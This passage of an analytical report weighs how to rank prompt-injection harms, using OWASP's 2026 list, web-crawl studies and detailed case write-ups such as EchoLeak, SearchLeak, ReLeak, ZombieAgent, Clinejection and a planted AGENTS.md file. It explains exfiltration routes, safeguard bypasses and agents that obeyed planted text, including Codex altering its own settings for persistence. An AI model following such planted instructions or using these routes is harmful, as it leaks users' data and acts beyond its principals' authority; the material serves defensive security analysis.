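and the lowest score would rank first. Prompt injection has *V* = 1. It fell outside the top ten in the record, so *D* is at least 11, and its score is at least 0.75 + 2.75 = 3.5. If "agree" means that sensitive information disclosure came second in both, its score is 2.0. If excessive agency came third in both, its score is 3.0. Prompt injection would then rank no higher than third.

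These positions are assumptions, but the result doesn't depend much on them. An entry that came second in the vote would finish behind prompt injection only if it came ninth or lower in the record, and those two positions are too far apart to call agreement. The formula does roughly fit misinformation, which OWASP ranked seventh. Placing tenth in the vote and first in the record would give it a score of 7.75.

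OWASP may instead have averaged scores, which show how far apart the entries were as well as their order. If prompt injection scored 100 out of 100 in the vote and zero in the record, its combined score would be 75. An entry that scored 80 in the record would overtake it with a vote score above about 73. Under this formula, prompt injection could stay first only if voters scored it far above every entry that featured heavily in the record.

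Another possibility is that judgment kept prompt injection in first place. The project leads say the incident record can move an entry by a "tier" when belief and evidence diverge widely. Prompt injection ranked first by belief and outside the top ten by evidence, which is a very wide divergence, yet it didn't move at all. Invicti says the record understates prompt injection because teams defend against it so well, and calls this the main reason it kept first place. If so, somebody discounted the data for prompt injection but not for misinformation.

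Whichever explanation is correct, first place reflects the opinion of practitioners and provides very little information about recorded incidents. That opinion still has value because people who attack and defend these systems for a living know about cases that no public database contains. But they also knew that OWASP had ranked prompt injection first twice before, which probably influenced some votes. The project's sponsors include WitnessAI and Evoke Security, which sell protection for AI systems. The voters may still be right, but their vote can't independently confirm the earlier lists.

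### Good defence or absent attackers

OWASP's reply to the low count is that "teams fight injection hard," so fewer successful attacks end up in public databases. The project leads call this a "defense effect." The argument becomes easier to assess if the number of recorded injection incidents is split into three factors:

recorded incidents = *A* × *s* × *r*.

Here *A* is the number of attempts, *s* is the share that succeed, and *r* is the share of successes that somebody notices, identifies as prompt injection and reports. OWASP attributes the low count to a small *s*, while a sceptic would attribute it to a small *A*. The count could be the same in either case, or if attacks were common and successful but *r* was close to zero.

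Invicti's claim that low incident numbers mean the defences are working goes further than the count supports, because a company that nobody attacks also has low numbers. The argument also risks being unfalsifiable if many incidents are taken as proof of the danger and few as proof of good defences. Teams also work hard to stop phishing and SQL injection, yet both still have long public records of incidents.

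If good defence is keeping incident numbers down, companies' logs should contain many serious attempts that their controls blocked. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail, which is consistent with this explanation, but without counts it is hard to know how many serious attackers are involved.

A second test is to look at badly protected systems. Zou and colleagues found most models of early 2025 easy to break. If there had been many attackers then, the agents that companies built on those models should have had many visible incidents. A researcher could also run a decoy, a deliberately weak agent with false data and a public email address, and count the attempts to exploit it. That count would show how many attempts an ordinary agent might face before any defence acts on them.

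Finding out whether *r* is small would require tracing incidents filed under other headings back to the text the model had read. There is good reason to expect some misfiling. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes how OWASP's 2026 document arranges the ten risks in three rings. Prompt injection is in the outer ring of entry points, excessive agency in the middle ring of amplifiers, and sensitive information disclosure in the centre with the final impacts. A single attack can pass through all three. Whoever reports it may know that data leaked without knowing why, and the classifiers can only sort what the report contains.

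Help Net Security quotes the project leads as saying that once a model becomes an actor with tools and memory, its risks belong on the separate list for agents. Injections can do the most damage in these systems. Successful attacks can also be concealed from the user, as many were in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied.

### What researchers find on the public web

Two studies measured attempts on the public web directly, by searching pages for text aimed at AI systems. They counted this text whether or not it would have worked, so their counts include attacks that defences would block. Strong defences might still lower the counts by discouraging people from planting the text at all.

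Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, mostly static and in English. It posted the results on 23 April 2026, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* (2026). The researchers first searched for familiar phrases such as variants of "ignore instructions." They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether the text belonged naturally on the page, and people checked the results. They needed this filtering because most matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

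Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners had hidden a prank that changed an assistant's tone, and others asked AI systems to add context to their summaries or to recommend their business. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, which would waste their resources. Google found few attempts to steal data, and these looked like experiments. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought them unlikely to succeed. It saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, and took this as a sign that attackers had not yet used the research on a large scale.

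*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) gives exact counts from the same archive. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches by grouping and manual inspection, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages came from only 285 hosts, about one in 87,000. Searches of two services that index internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections.

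Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common one was an instruction to return random numbers. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and about 3,000 were meant to expose automated visitors. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections, though an attacker could also be a site operator. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from users posting comments and similar material on someone else's site, the closest match to an attacker planting text on a page the victim trusts.

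Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which they asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing injections. At worst, smaller models obeyed 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These injections may therefore cause few incidents partly because they are crude and today's models ignore most of them. That would be a kind of defence, but the credit would go largely to the developers who trained the models rather than to the security teams in OWASP's explanation.

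For the public web up to early 2026, these findings support the sceptic's view more than OWASP's. There was a lot of planted text, but most of it came from site owners who wanted to annoy, deter or influence AI systems, and there was little sign of organised crime.

However, the studies would have missed the most dangerous attacks. Both began with lists of known phrases, so they found injections that use those phrases. This method partly explains why Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of injections try to override the model's task directly. A well-disguised email like the one OpenAI described in March 2026 might contain none of the listed phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out private mail, pages behind a login and most social media. An attacker who wants one company's data has no reason to publish the attack where an archive will copy it.

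### Whether the attackers are arriving

Google repeated its search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base, and three months is a short period for judging a trend. Google nevertheless expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because it thinks criminals can now gain more from them with less effort. Injection used to be difficult, and even a compromised AI system was often unreliable at carrying out the attacker's instructions. More capable agents are more useful to an attacker, and criminals can now use their own agents to help prepare attacks.

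There is some later evidence that this is happening. On 13 August 2026, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. People rarely build tools for a technique they don't expect to use, so the report weakens the claim that attackers have no interest in it. But developing a tool doesn't mean an attack will succeed, and the report appeared months after both web studies had collected their data, so it doesn't change what they found.

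If Google's explanation is right, the low incident count depends partly on conditions that are changing. A company that chooses an agent's permissions today may keep them for years, so it could reasonably put more weight on where attackers are heading than on one year's incident record. A company whose chatbot has nothing worth stealing has less reason to do so, and can wait for better evidence.

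### What OWASP's categories count

The definitions that Infosecurity Magazine and Invicti report show why the order of the 2026 list can't be used to rank the harms that an injection can cause. Four entries resemble those harms, with data disclosure first, followed by unauthorized action, loss of availability and deception of users.

| OWASP entry and 2026 rank | Nearest harm | Cases in the entry that need no injection |
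|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure, 2 | Data disclosure | Users enter personal data or passwords by accident, and the model later reveals them |
| Excessive agency, 3 | Unauthorized action | An agent acts on an unexpected or ambiguous output |
| Unbounded consumption, 6 | Loss of availability | A thief runs up costs with stolen credentials, or somebody copies a model through repeated queries |
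| Misinformation, 7 | Deception of users | The model makes something up, misreads an ambiguous prompt or repeats a bias in its data |

In Invicti's own example of misinformation, a coding assistant reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist and an engineer loses three hours looking for it, with no attacker involved. Cases like this helped push the entry up the list, so its high position in the incident record is evidence about how reliable models are, but almost none about how often somebody uses an injection to deceive a user. Unbounded consumption has the same problem. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget just as an attacker can.

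To count injection harms from these entries, a researcher would need to know what share of the incidents in each began with an injection. If injections caused, for example, one in a hundred disclosure incidents but one in five cases of excessive agency, excessive agency could include more injection damage even with far fewer incidents. In the final ranks, the vote also counts three times as much as the incidents.

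DCOD lists the impacts at the centre of OWASP's three rings as disclosure of confidential data, excessive consumption of resources and misinformation. The centre also omits unauthorized action, because the diagram puts excessive agency in the middle ring as something that makes other impacts worse. But an assistant that deletes a folder of contracts has caused serious harm, even if it hasn't leaked anything, misinformed anyone or used excessive resources. Eric concludes from the diagram that a team can't use the order of the ten entries to decide what to fix first, and has to start with the impact its own system can least tolerate.

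## The case for ranking data disclosure first

For many companies, the least tolerable harm is an outsider reading their private data. OWASP's 2026 list ranks disclosure second, behind prompt injection itself, and there is a good argument for ranking it first among the harms an injection can cause.

Companies deploy assistants largely to read private data. An assistant that answers questions about work has to search mail, files and chat history, and it usually does so without asking for approval. Some products make the user approve outgoing emails, but few people would use one that required approval for every search. An injected instruction to look something up therefore begins with a step the assistant routinely takes.

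A leak is also hard to reverse. In the workplace assistant example, the company may be able to restore the deleted contracts folder from a backup and can correct the supplier's bank details if someone notices in time, but it can't take back a colleague's home address. Some leaked data does less lasting harm, since a company can change a password and a login code soon expires, but nobody can reissue a medical history or an acquisition plan. The company also has to know about a leak before it can change the password or warn the people affected, which the law may require. Several of the attacks below gave the victim little or no sign of what had happened.

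Attackers seem to want data too. OpenAI reports that the attacks it sees people develop against ChatGPT are most often designed to take secret information from a conversation and send it to a third party. OpenAI gives no counts, and some of these attacks could be the work of security researchers rather than criminals. But few other companies can observe so many attempts on a single product.

### The lethal trifecta

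Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

The attack needs untrusted content, private data and an outward channel. Without untrusted content, the attacker can't get instructions to the model. If the agent has no private data, the instructions may work, but there is nothing to steal. If it has no outward channel, the model may still collect the secrets and put them in its answer, but the answer goes only to the employee, who was already entitled to see them. Removing any one of the three protects the data without relying on recognising an attack, as a filter does. A team can check whether one is missing by reviewing the agent's tools and permissions, without estimating an attack success rate.

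Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three capabilities at once. This is harder than it sounds because a single tool can supply more than one. His example is GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to tools. An agent using the connector could read public issue reports that anyone can file, read private code, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that carried the private code out. Even an email tool that can only read messages supplies two of the three, because the mailbox holds private mail and strangers can send messages to it.

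Most workplace assistants would lose their purpose without private data or incoming mail, so the outward channel is usually the part to remove. Willison lists 17 cases, from April 2023 to June 2025, in which researchers reported this kind of theft in working products. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel. This stops the theft but doesn't make the model better at ignoring planted text.

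### How the data gets out

The planted content first has to reach the context window. An assistant typically retrieves documents that resemble the user's question, so the attacker has to write one that resembles a question the user will probably ask.

The model then gathers the data. An outsider rarely knows which secrets a company holds, but the planted text can let the model choose what to collect. The model may pick from what is already in the context window or search for more.

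Finally, the data has to reach the attacker, usually inside a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a web page sends the site the full address, which sites commonly log. The part of the address after the site's name can contain a person's name or the subject of an email, which an attacker who owns the site can then read in the log.

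| Exit | How the data leaves | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The answer contains an image with the data in its address, and the browser requests the image | Nothing |
| Link preview | A messaging app requests a link in the answer so that it can show a preview | Nothing |
| Ordinary link | The answer contains a link with the data in its address | Click the link |
| Web tool | The agent itself requests an address that contains the data | Nothing, unless the tool needs approval |
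| Message or shared record | The agent sends the data to the attacker or writes it somewhere the attacker can read | Nothing, unless the tool needs approval |

Some of these exits come from convenience features. The security firm PromptArmor warns that link previews let a link leak data automatically, without the user having to click it. People who use the agent OpenClaw through the messaging app Telegram are exposed to this by default.

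Web tools can also leak data. *Takedown* (2025), a study of coding agents, found one that fetched web pages without the user's approval. Its context window normally held the contents of the programmer's open files. Attackers could send out any file's contents by combining the web tool with other flaws that let them read files.

Where a request starts affects whether anyone notices it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Hidden text in an email made the agent search the inbox and request a web address containing what it found. The request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and her employer's monitoring of her computer might not record it. The researchers behind ShadowLeak reported that it worked every time in repeated tests.

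### EchoLeak

The best-documented disclosure flaw is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The security firm Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and Teams chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

The attacker needed an employee's email address and one email of ordinary text, but no malware or account at the company. The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email.

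To make that more likely, the researchers wrote one very long email. Ravia explains this by assuming that Copilot represents each piece of text as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and retrieves the pieces nearest to the question. A short email would occupy one point, near only a few questions. Copilot would split a long email into pieces, so the researchers gave each piece a heading on a different workplace topic, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions under each one. Microsoft hasn't published how Copilot's retrieval works, so the explanation is partly a guess, but in the researchers' tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

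Four safeguards then failed in turn.

1. Microsoft's classifier scanned incoming text for injections. The researchers wrote the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.
2. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. But Markdown, the notation chatbots use for formatting, also allows a writer to put a link's address on a separate line, and the filter missed links in that form. This gave the researchers an attack that needed one click. The same notation works for images, which a browser loads without a click.
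3. The browser enforced a content security policy, a list of sites from which the Copilot page could load images. The attacker's site wasn't on the list, but Microsoft's own services were. The researchers first found a route through SharePoint that required the employee to accept an invitation. They then found a Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, with no invitation needed. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.
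4. Copilot normally names the sources of an answer. The email asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

The attack could expose anything in the model's context window, including the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had retrieved. In their academic reconstruction, *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) note that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

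Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began a fix in the spring and completed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies published the details on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips outside content of the kinds of links and images the attack used, which makes it harder to send data out. Microsoft also reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of outside email and so reduce the untrusted content it reads.

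Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. In GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after publication. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to steal data from a product in use. This is true only in that the researchers' attack worked on the real product.

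The claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack of its kind also needs some qualification. Ravia bases it on earlier attacks having either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or extracted only limited data. Willison (2025), however, describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak strengthens the case for ranking disclosure first because one email got past several recommended defences that a large company had set up against this harm.

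### Two reports of 2026

*SearchLeak*, published in June 2026 by the data-security firm Varonis, describes a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. The victim had to click one link. It went to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to stop it. The address also contained search text, which Copilot treated as instructions. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and produced an answer containing an image whose address contained the title of an email.

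To guard against this, Copilot wrapped each completed answer so that the browser would display any image code as plain characters. But the browser shows an answer while the model is still generating it, so it had already requested the image. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address from its own servers.

An attacker who steals an email's subject line may be able to take over another account, because login emails often put the security code there. Disclosure can therefore lead to unauthorized access in systems that the assistant has no connection to. Varonis says the flaw also exposed meeting details and company files, although in its worked example the attacker takes only a subject line. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

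In December, the team that had found EchoLeak reported three more zero-click routes out of Copilot. By then the team belonged to Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced the findings, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the details. Each attack began with an email that Microsoft's classifier missed, as EchoLeak had. They differed in how the data left:

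- Copilot put the data in an image address, and Bing fetched it.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an address, and Microsoft's background systems requested that address while processing the file.
- Copilot ran Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no access to outside networks. The researchers found a way around the restriction, and the code sent the data out directly.

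Microsoft fixed the sandbox in September and the other two in November. Cato knew of no affected customers. Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in claiming that the industry has made "too little progress", but the sequence of flaws supports the claim. In EchoLeak, the data left through a Microsoft service that the browser's policy trusted. Varonis disclosed a leak through Bing in June 2026, and five months later Microsoft had to close another route through Bing. Varonis also disclosed a separate Copilot leak, called CoSnitch, in August, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

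### Leaks of hidden instructions

Some reported disclosures involve only the system prompt. Akamai's *Prompt Leaking Risks and Prevention Guide* gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose leaked instructions revealed its internal rules and its codename, "Sydney". Such a leak shows competitors how a company built its product and may help an attacker get around the rules.

A leaked system prompt usually does much less harm than leaked user data, and the harm falls on the developer. It is also easier to avoid. Rehberger points out that a user can often extract the system prompt easily, and advises developers not to put anything sensitive in it. A developer who follows this advice loses little if the prompt leaks. If the developer stored a password there, the damage is whatever someone can do with the password. Counting every leaked system prompt as a disclosure flaw therefore overstates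 the case for ranking disclosure first.

Akamai also describes employees pasting confidential material into chatbots, as Samsung staff did in 2023. These leaks may be serious, but they don't involve prompt injection.

A chatbot's own user can still steal valuable data if the chatbot has access to other people's records. Suppose a shop connects its chatbot to its order database, and a customer types an injection asking for someone else's address. The chatbot's reply goes straight to the attacker, so blocking images and links would not prevent the theft. The shop has to make sure the database returns only the records this customer is entitled to see.

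### Safe Url

Safe Url, OpenAI's main control on outgoing data, is meant to catch cases where the model has already followed the planted text and is about to send information in a web address.

OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at the attacker's. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. The redirect problem is similar to the weakness in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, where a trusted Microsoft service passed the request on.

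Safe Url checks the exact address instead. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses in an index and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address the agent wants to load is in this index, nobody can have built it from the current user's secrets, so the agent loads it automatically. If it isn't, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another way or shows the user a warning with the information that loading the address would send. OpenAI also uses Safe Url in its Atlas browser and Deep Research.

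In its two posts on Safe Url, OpenAI doesn't say what share of leaks it stops or how often it interrupts harmless browsing. The most detailed evidence comes from an attack on an earlier rule that let ChatGPT open an address only exactly as it had received it. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the security firm got around this rule with an email containing a ready-made address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening these addresses one after another, so it never had to alter one. Radware reported the attack in September 2025 and says an improved version worked every time. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December.

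The same trick could work against Safe Url if the attacker uses pages that are already in the index. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog, notes that OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its technical paper. Each address is public, but the agent's choice of address reveals something. If the attacker can choose among *N* indexed pages, one visit carries at most

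log₂ *N* bits.

With 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, the agent reveals one character per visit. Rehberger suggests that any large blog probably has that many pages in the index already. With 1,000 pages, each visit can reveal three digits, so the agent could leak a six-digit login code in two visits. Leaking 40 characters of text would take 40 visits with 36 pages, or about 21 with 1,000. Safe Url therefore slows the theft of a long document but offers less protection for a short secret.

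The attacker also faces practical obstacles. The model has to follow a long code table correctly, requests may arrive out of order, and a browser might not request the same page twice. Rehberger recommends that OpenAI stop agents from visiting an address more than once in a session. Radware had already used a separate address for each character in each position, which would get around that limit. However, 40 characters would require 1,440 pages in the index.

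Safe Url also protects only the products that use it. OpenAI introduced a first version in December 2023, after Rehberger reported the image exploit earlier that year, but its phone apps and its later Mac app lacked the check at first. Attackers can also extract data without using a web address they chose. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports on a flaw that the security firm Check Point disclosed in September 2026. ChatGPT runs code in isolated containers, but containers belonging to different users could all write notes to the same internal software store. An attacker left instructions there. The victim's agent followed them, retrieved email data and left it in the store for the attacker to collect. OpenAI has since blocked this method.

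### Whether published flaws overstate the share of leaks

Researchers can demonstrate a leak cheaply. They need a test account, some invented secrets and a server they control, and the stolen text in the server's log proves that the attack worked. To show that an assistant can deceive someone into paying a false invoice, they would ideally need a person who believes it. If researchers were four times as likely to find and publish a leak as a deception flaw, then leaks would outnumber deception flaws by four to one in print even if both were equally common in products. (The bias is weaker for unauthorized actions, because a deleted file is also easy to show.)

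Once researchers knew that images could carry data out, they could also try the same method on every new assistant. The 17 cases on Willison's list and the eleven products on Rehberger's suggest that many developers made the same mistake. The lists don't show how often criminals exploited it, and neither EchoLeak nor ReLeak has any known victims.

Some of these flaws were hard to find. Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that his team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. Finding such flaws may be getting easier, since the ReLeak researchers used AI agents to write and test their malicious prompts. That would help criminals as well as researchers, and more leaks would be published.

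The objection is valid against using the number of published flaws to show that disclosure is the most common harm. OpenAI's observation about attacks on ChatGPT is better evidence, but Google's search of the public web found few attempts to steal data. Both could be right, since Google's search left out private mail. The argument from access and irreversibility is stronger because it doesn't depend on how often attacks happen. A company can work out for itself which data its assistant can read and how much harm an outsider could do with it.

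### What closing the exits leaves

The other objection starts from the trifecta. If removing the outward channel stops the theft, a company can eliminate much of this harm with one well-understood measure, but the other harms would remain. An assistant that cannot contact the outside can still delete the contracts folder, give the employee false bank details or refuse to summarise her mail. Radware's researchers got ChatGPT to give harmful advice by altering a user's medical history in its long-term memory, and no data had to leave.

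This is a good reason to close the exits early, since that takes less work than making a model immune to planted text. But it is a weaker reason to rank disclosure low, because companies keep finding that exits they thought were closed are still open. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that the workplace agent Rovo leaked data despite a setting that let organizations restrict its web searches. Copilot's sandbox was also supposed to be cut off from outside networks, and ChatGPT's containers from one another.

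Some channels also have to stay open because the product needs them. An assistant that writes to customers must be able to send email, and Safe Url's check on web addresses would not stop it from putting a secret in the body of a message. The company can limit the recipients or require an employee to approve each message, but it can't remove the channel. Disclosure therefore remains a serious risk for this assistant even after the company has blocked every unwanted image and link. The objection is much stronger for an assistant that only answers questions inside a closed network, where the company has more reason to worry about what the assistant might change or lead employees to believe.

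## The case for ranking unauthorized actions first

The case for ranking unauthorized actions first is that once a model can call tools, an injection can make it do anything those tools allow, and stealing data is only one possibility. An attacker who can use a send function to leak a colleague's address can also use it to send a forged payment order.

The argument gets stronger as the tools become more powerful. An attacker who can only read an employee's files can copy them, but one who can run code on her computer can also alter them, lock her out and use her accounts to reach other systems. The worst unauthorized action therefore usually includes the worst disclosure, while a disclosure leads to further actions only if the stolen data is something like a password. OWASP moved excessive agency up to third place in 2026, which fits this view.

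### The confused deputy and the worst-case rule

The confused deputy problem existed long before language models. Suppose an office printing service can write to every folder, and a clerk with no access to payroll asks it to save a log file over the payroll records. The service checks its own permissions instead of the clerk's and overwrites the records. The developer can fix this by making the service check the requester's permissions.

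Developers can't fix a language model this way, as David C argues. The clerk's request reaches the printing service with the clerk's name attached. But when the workplace assistant outputs a request to send a message, both the employee's question and the stranger's email have influenced it, and nothing in the request shows which one prompted it.

His rule for estimating the impact is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to the tools and take the worst outcome. For the workplace assistant, a security team would ask what the stranger could do with the employee's mailbox, documents and send function. The team doesn't have to guess how an attacker would word the injection or whether a filter would catch it. But the rule ignores likelihood, so it gives the same estimate for a model that attackers fool half the time as for one they fool once in 500 attempts.

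### From an issue title to a software release

Cline is an open-source coding tool whose makers have claimed five million installs. Its developers work on GitHub, a site for hosting code, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to read and answer new issues. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the agent could run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

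The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and described it, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*. An attack would go like this:

1. The attacker opens an issue, and the application pastes its title into the model's prompt. Khan's test title imitated a tool error and said the agent had to install a helper package before it could continue.
2. The model runs the install command. The package contains a script that runs automatically during installation, so the model has no chance to inspect it.
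3. The attacker's code now runs on a temporary machine with few permissions. But that machine shares a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse, with the job that publishes Cline's nightly release. The code fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, which makes GitHub delete the legitimate files, and puts altered ones in their place.
4. The nightly job loads the altered files, and they copy its publishing tokens to the attacker.
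5. The attacker uses a token to publish a new version of Cline. The tokens for nightly releases also work for the main product, so the attacker's code reaches developers who install or update it.

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository, and the model, Claude Opus 4.5, followed the planted title every time. The same model had resisted 99.5% of the attempts in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. The results probably differ because Cline's application put the title inside the developer's own instructions, whereas the contestants planted text in material the agent read while it worked.

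Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no response and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public library that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February someone used the token that was still active to publish version 2.3.0. People downloaded that version roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours or so it stayed up, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a post from the grith.ai blog.

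This was a real compromise with mild consequences. The release was identical to the previous one except that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. Rizwan says nobody delivered malicious code or took user data, and OpenClaw poses no security risk. The grith.ai post emphasizes that OpenClaw has full access to the system and that users never agreed to install it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an analysis of the incident, considers the evidence consistent with a researcher's demonstration rather than a malicious campaign.

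The attack probably began with an injection, but this is not certain. Khan found signs that somebody had poisoned the cache, perhaps with a tool Khan himself had published, but he calls the issue agent only "the most obvious path". The incident analysis is more definite, naming an injected issue title as the route and dating the credential theft to 27 January. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used this route but does not identify the issue that started the attack.

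The worst-case rule can be hard to apply, as this case shows. The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write on issues, so anyone who checked only those permissions would have expected little worse than vandalised issues. Because of the shell and the shared cache, the worst case was actually a malicious update for everyone who used Cline. Rizwan now describes the set-up as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", which applies the NCSC's rule in hindsight.

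The theft of the tokens was itself a disclosure, but it would have done little harm if Cline had revoked them in time. The damage came from what somebody published with a stolen token.

### Tools that do more than their descriptions suggest

Microsoft (2026) describes two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. To demonstrate the first, its researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search function with "Paris" as the city, and the framework pasted that word into a line of Python code and ran the line. SQL injection exploits the same mistake. A crafted prompt got the model to supply a "city" that closed the quotation mark and continued with the attacker's code. The framework checked the line against a list of forbidden names, but the researchers reached the operating system using names that weren't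 on the list. A single prompt opened the calculator on the machine running the agent, which is a common, harmless way to show that an attacker can run code.

The second flaw let an attacker escape the sandbox where the agent ran code. A developer had accidentally marked a helper function that copied files from the sandbox to the host machine as a tool the model could call. An injection could therefore make the agent write a malicious script in the sandbox and copy it into the Windows startup folder, where it would run the next time the user signed in. The upload function had a similar flaw and could copy passwords or keys from the host into the sandbox.

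Both were demonstrations. Microsoft has fixed the flaws and reports no attacks that used them, although it gives customers searches to run for signs of earlier break-ins. The first flaw affected only agents that used a particular search component with its default settings. Developers could properly fix these flaws by removing a function from the model's tools and restricting what the search code accepted, which isn't possible for the model's underlying weakness. Microsoft advises treating every tool parameter that the model can influence as if the attacker had written it.

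The hotel search would have looked harmless on a list of tools, because it only reads data. Even an accurate list can soon be out of date. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports a survey by PromptArmor of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 changed within six weeks. The Dropbox connector had grown from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, including four that could. A company that worked out the worst case when it approved that connector would need to work it out again.

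### The attacks published from July 2026

The Next Web presents the connector survey and three attacks, all from July, as examples of one problem. Only one of the attacks is a prompt injection, an email that gets an agent to save false instructions in its long-term memory. It worked in more than half of cases, without any warning to the user. In another attack, a malicious browser extension forges a click that Anthropic's browser agent accepts as the user's. In the third, researchers corrupt a model through its training data.

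A saved instruction can cause the same unauthorized action many times. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) gives the example of an email that tells the agent to copy an outside address on every proposal and contract it sends. The employee would approve each message for a good reason, and the outside address would get a copy. The researchers used invented data and no real users, and also tested a countermeasure that made the attack much less effective.

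The other July attacks targeted coding agents. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, demonstrated how a clean-looking repository could lead Claude Code to give an attacker remote control of the machine. A week later the AI Now Institute, a research group, published an attack on agents meant to check code for danger. openmatter's *Industry Updates* says the team planted a note in a package's documentation recommending a routine security script. When the researchers asked for a review in autonomous mode, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ran the script, which launched a hidden program. The same text worked on four models from the two companies.

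In another demonstration, in August, the security firm Zenity used one email to attack a browser agent. According to Notebookcheck, the user asked Claude in Chrome to summarise her inbox, and the agent then leaked her Gmail, shared her whole Google Drive with the attacker and let the attacker take over her Slack, X and Claude accounts.

A real attempt became public in October. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the firm Forever Security found a planted file called AGENTS.md on a customer's computer. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents instructions about a project. This one contained instructions meant to make an agent install a malicious package, but Forever's software blocked the attempt. Nobody knows how the file got there, but a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without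 the user's approval.

In Forever's tests, when the researchers opened Codex in that folder, it installed the package more than 90% of the time. It first changed its own settings so that every later session on the computer would run the attacker's command. Claude Code resisted the same approach better. The researchers wrote a different file for it that presented the new server as a company's internal gateway, and Claude Code complied about half the time. They then used the login token it sent them to take over the account.

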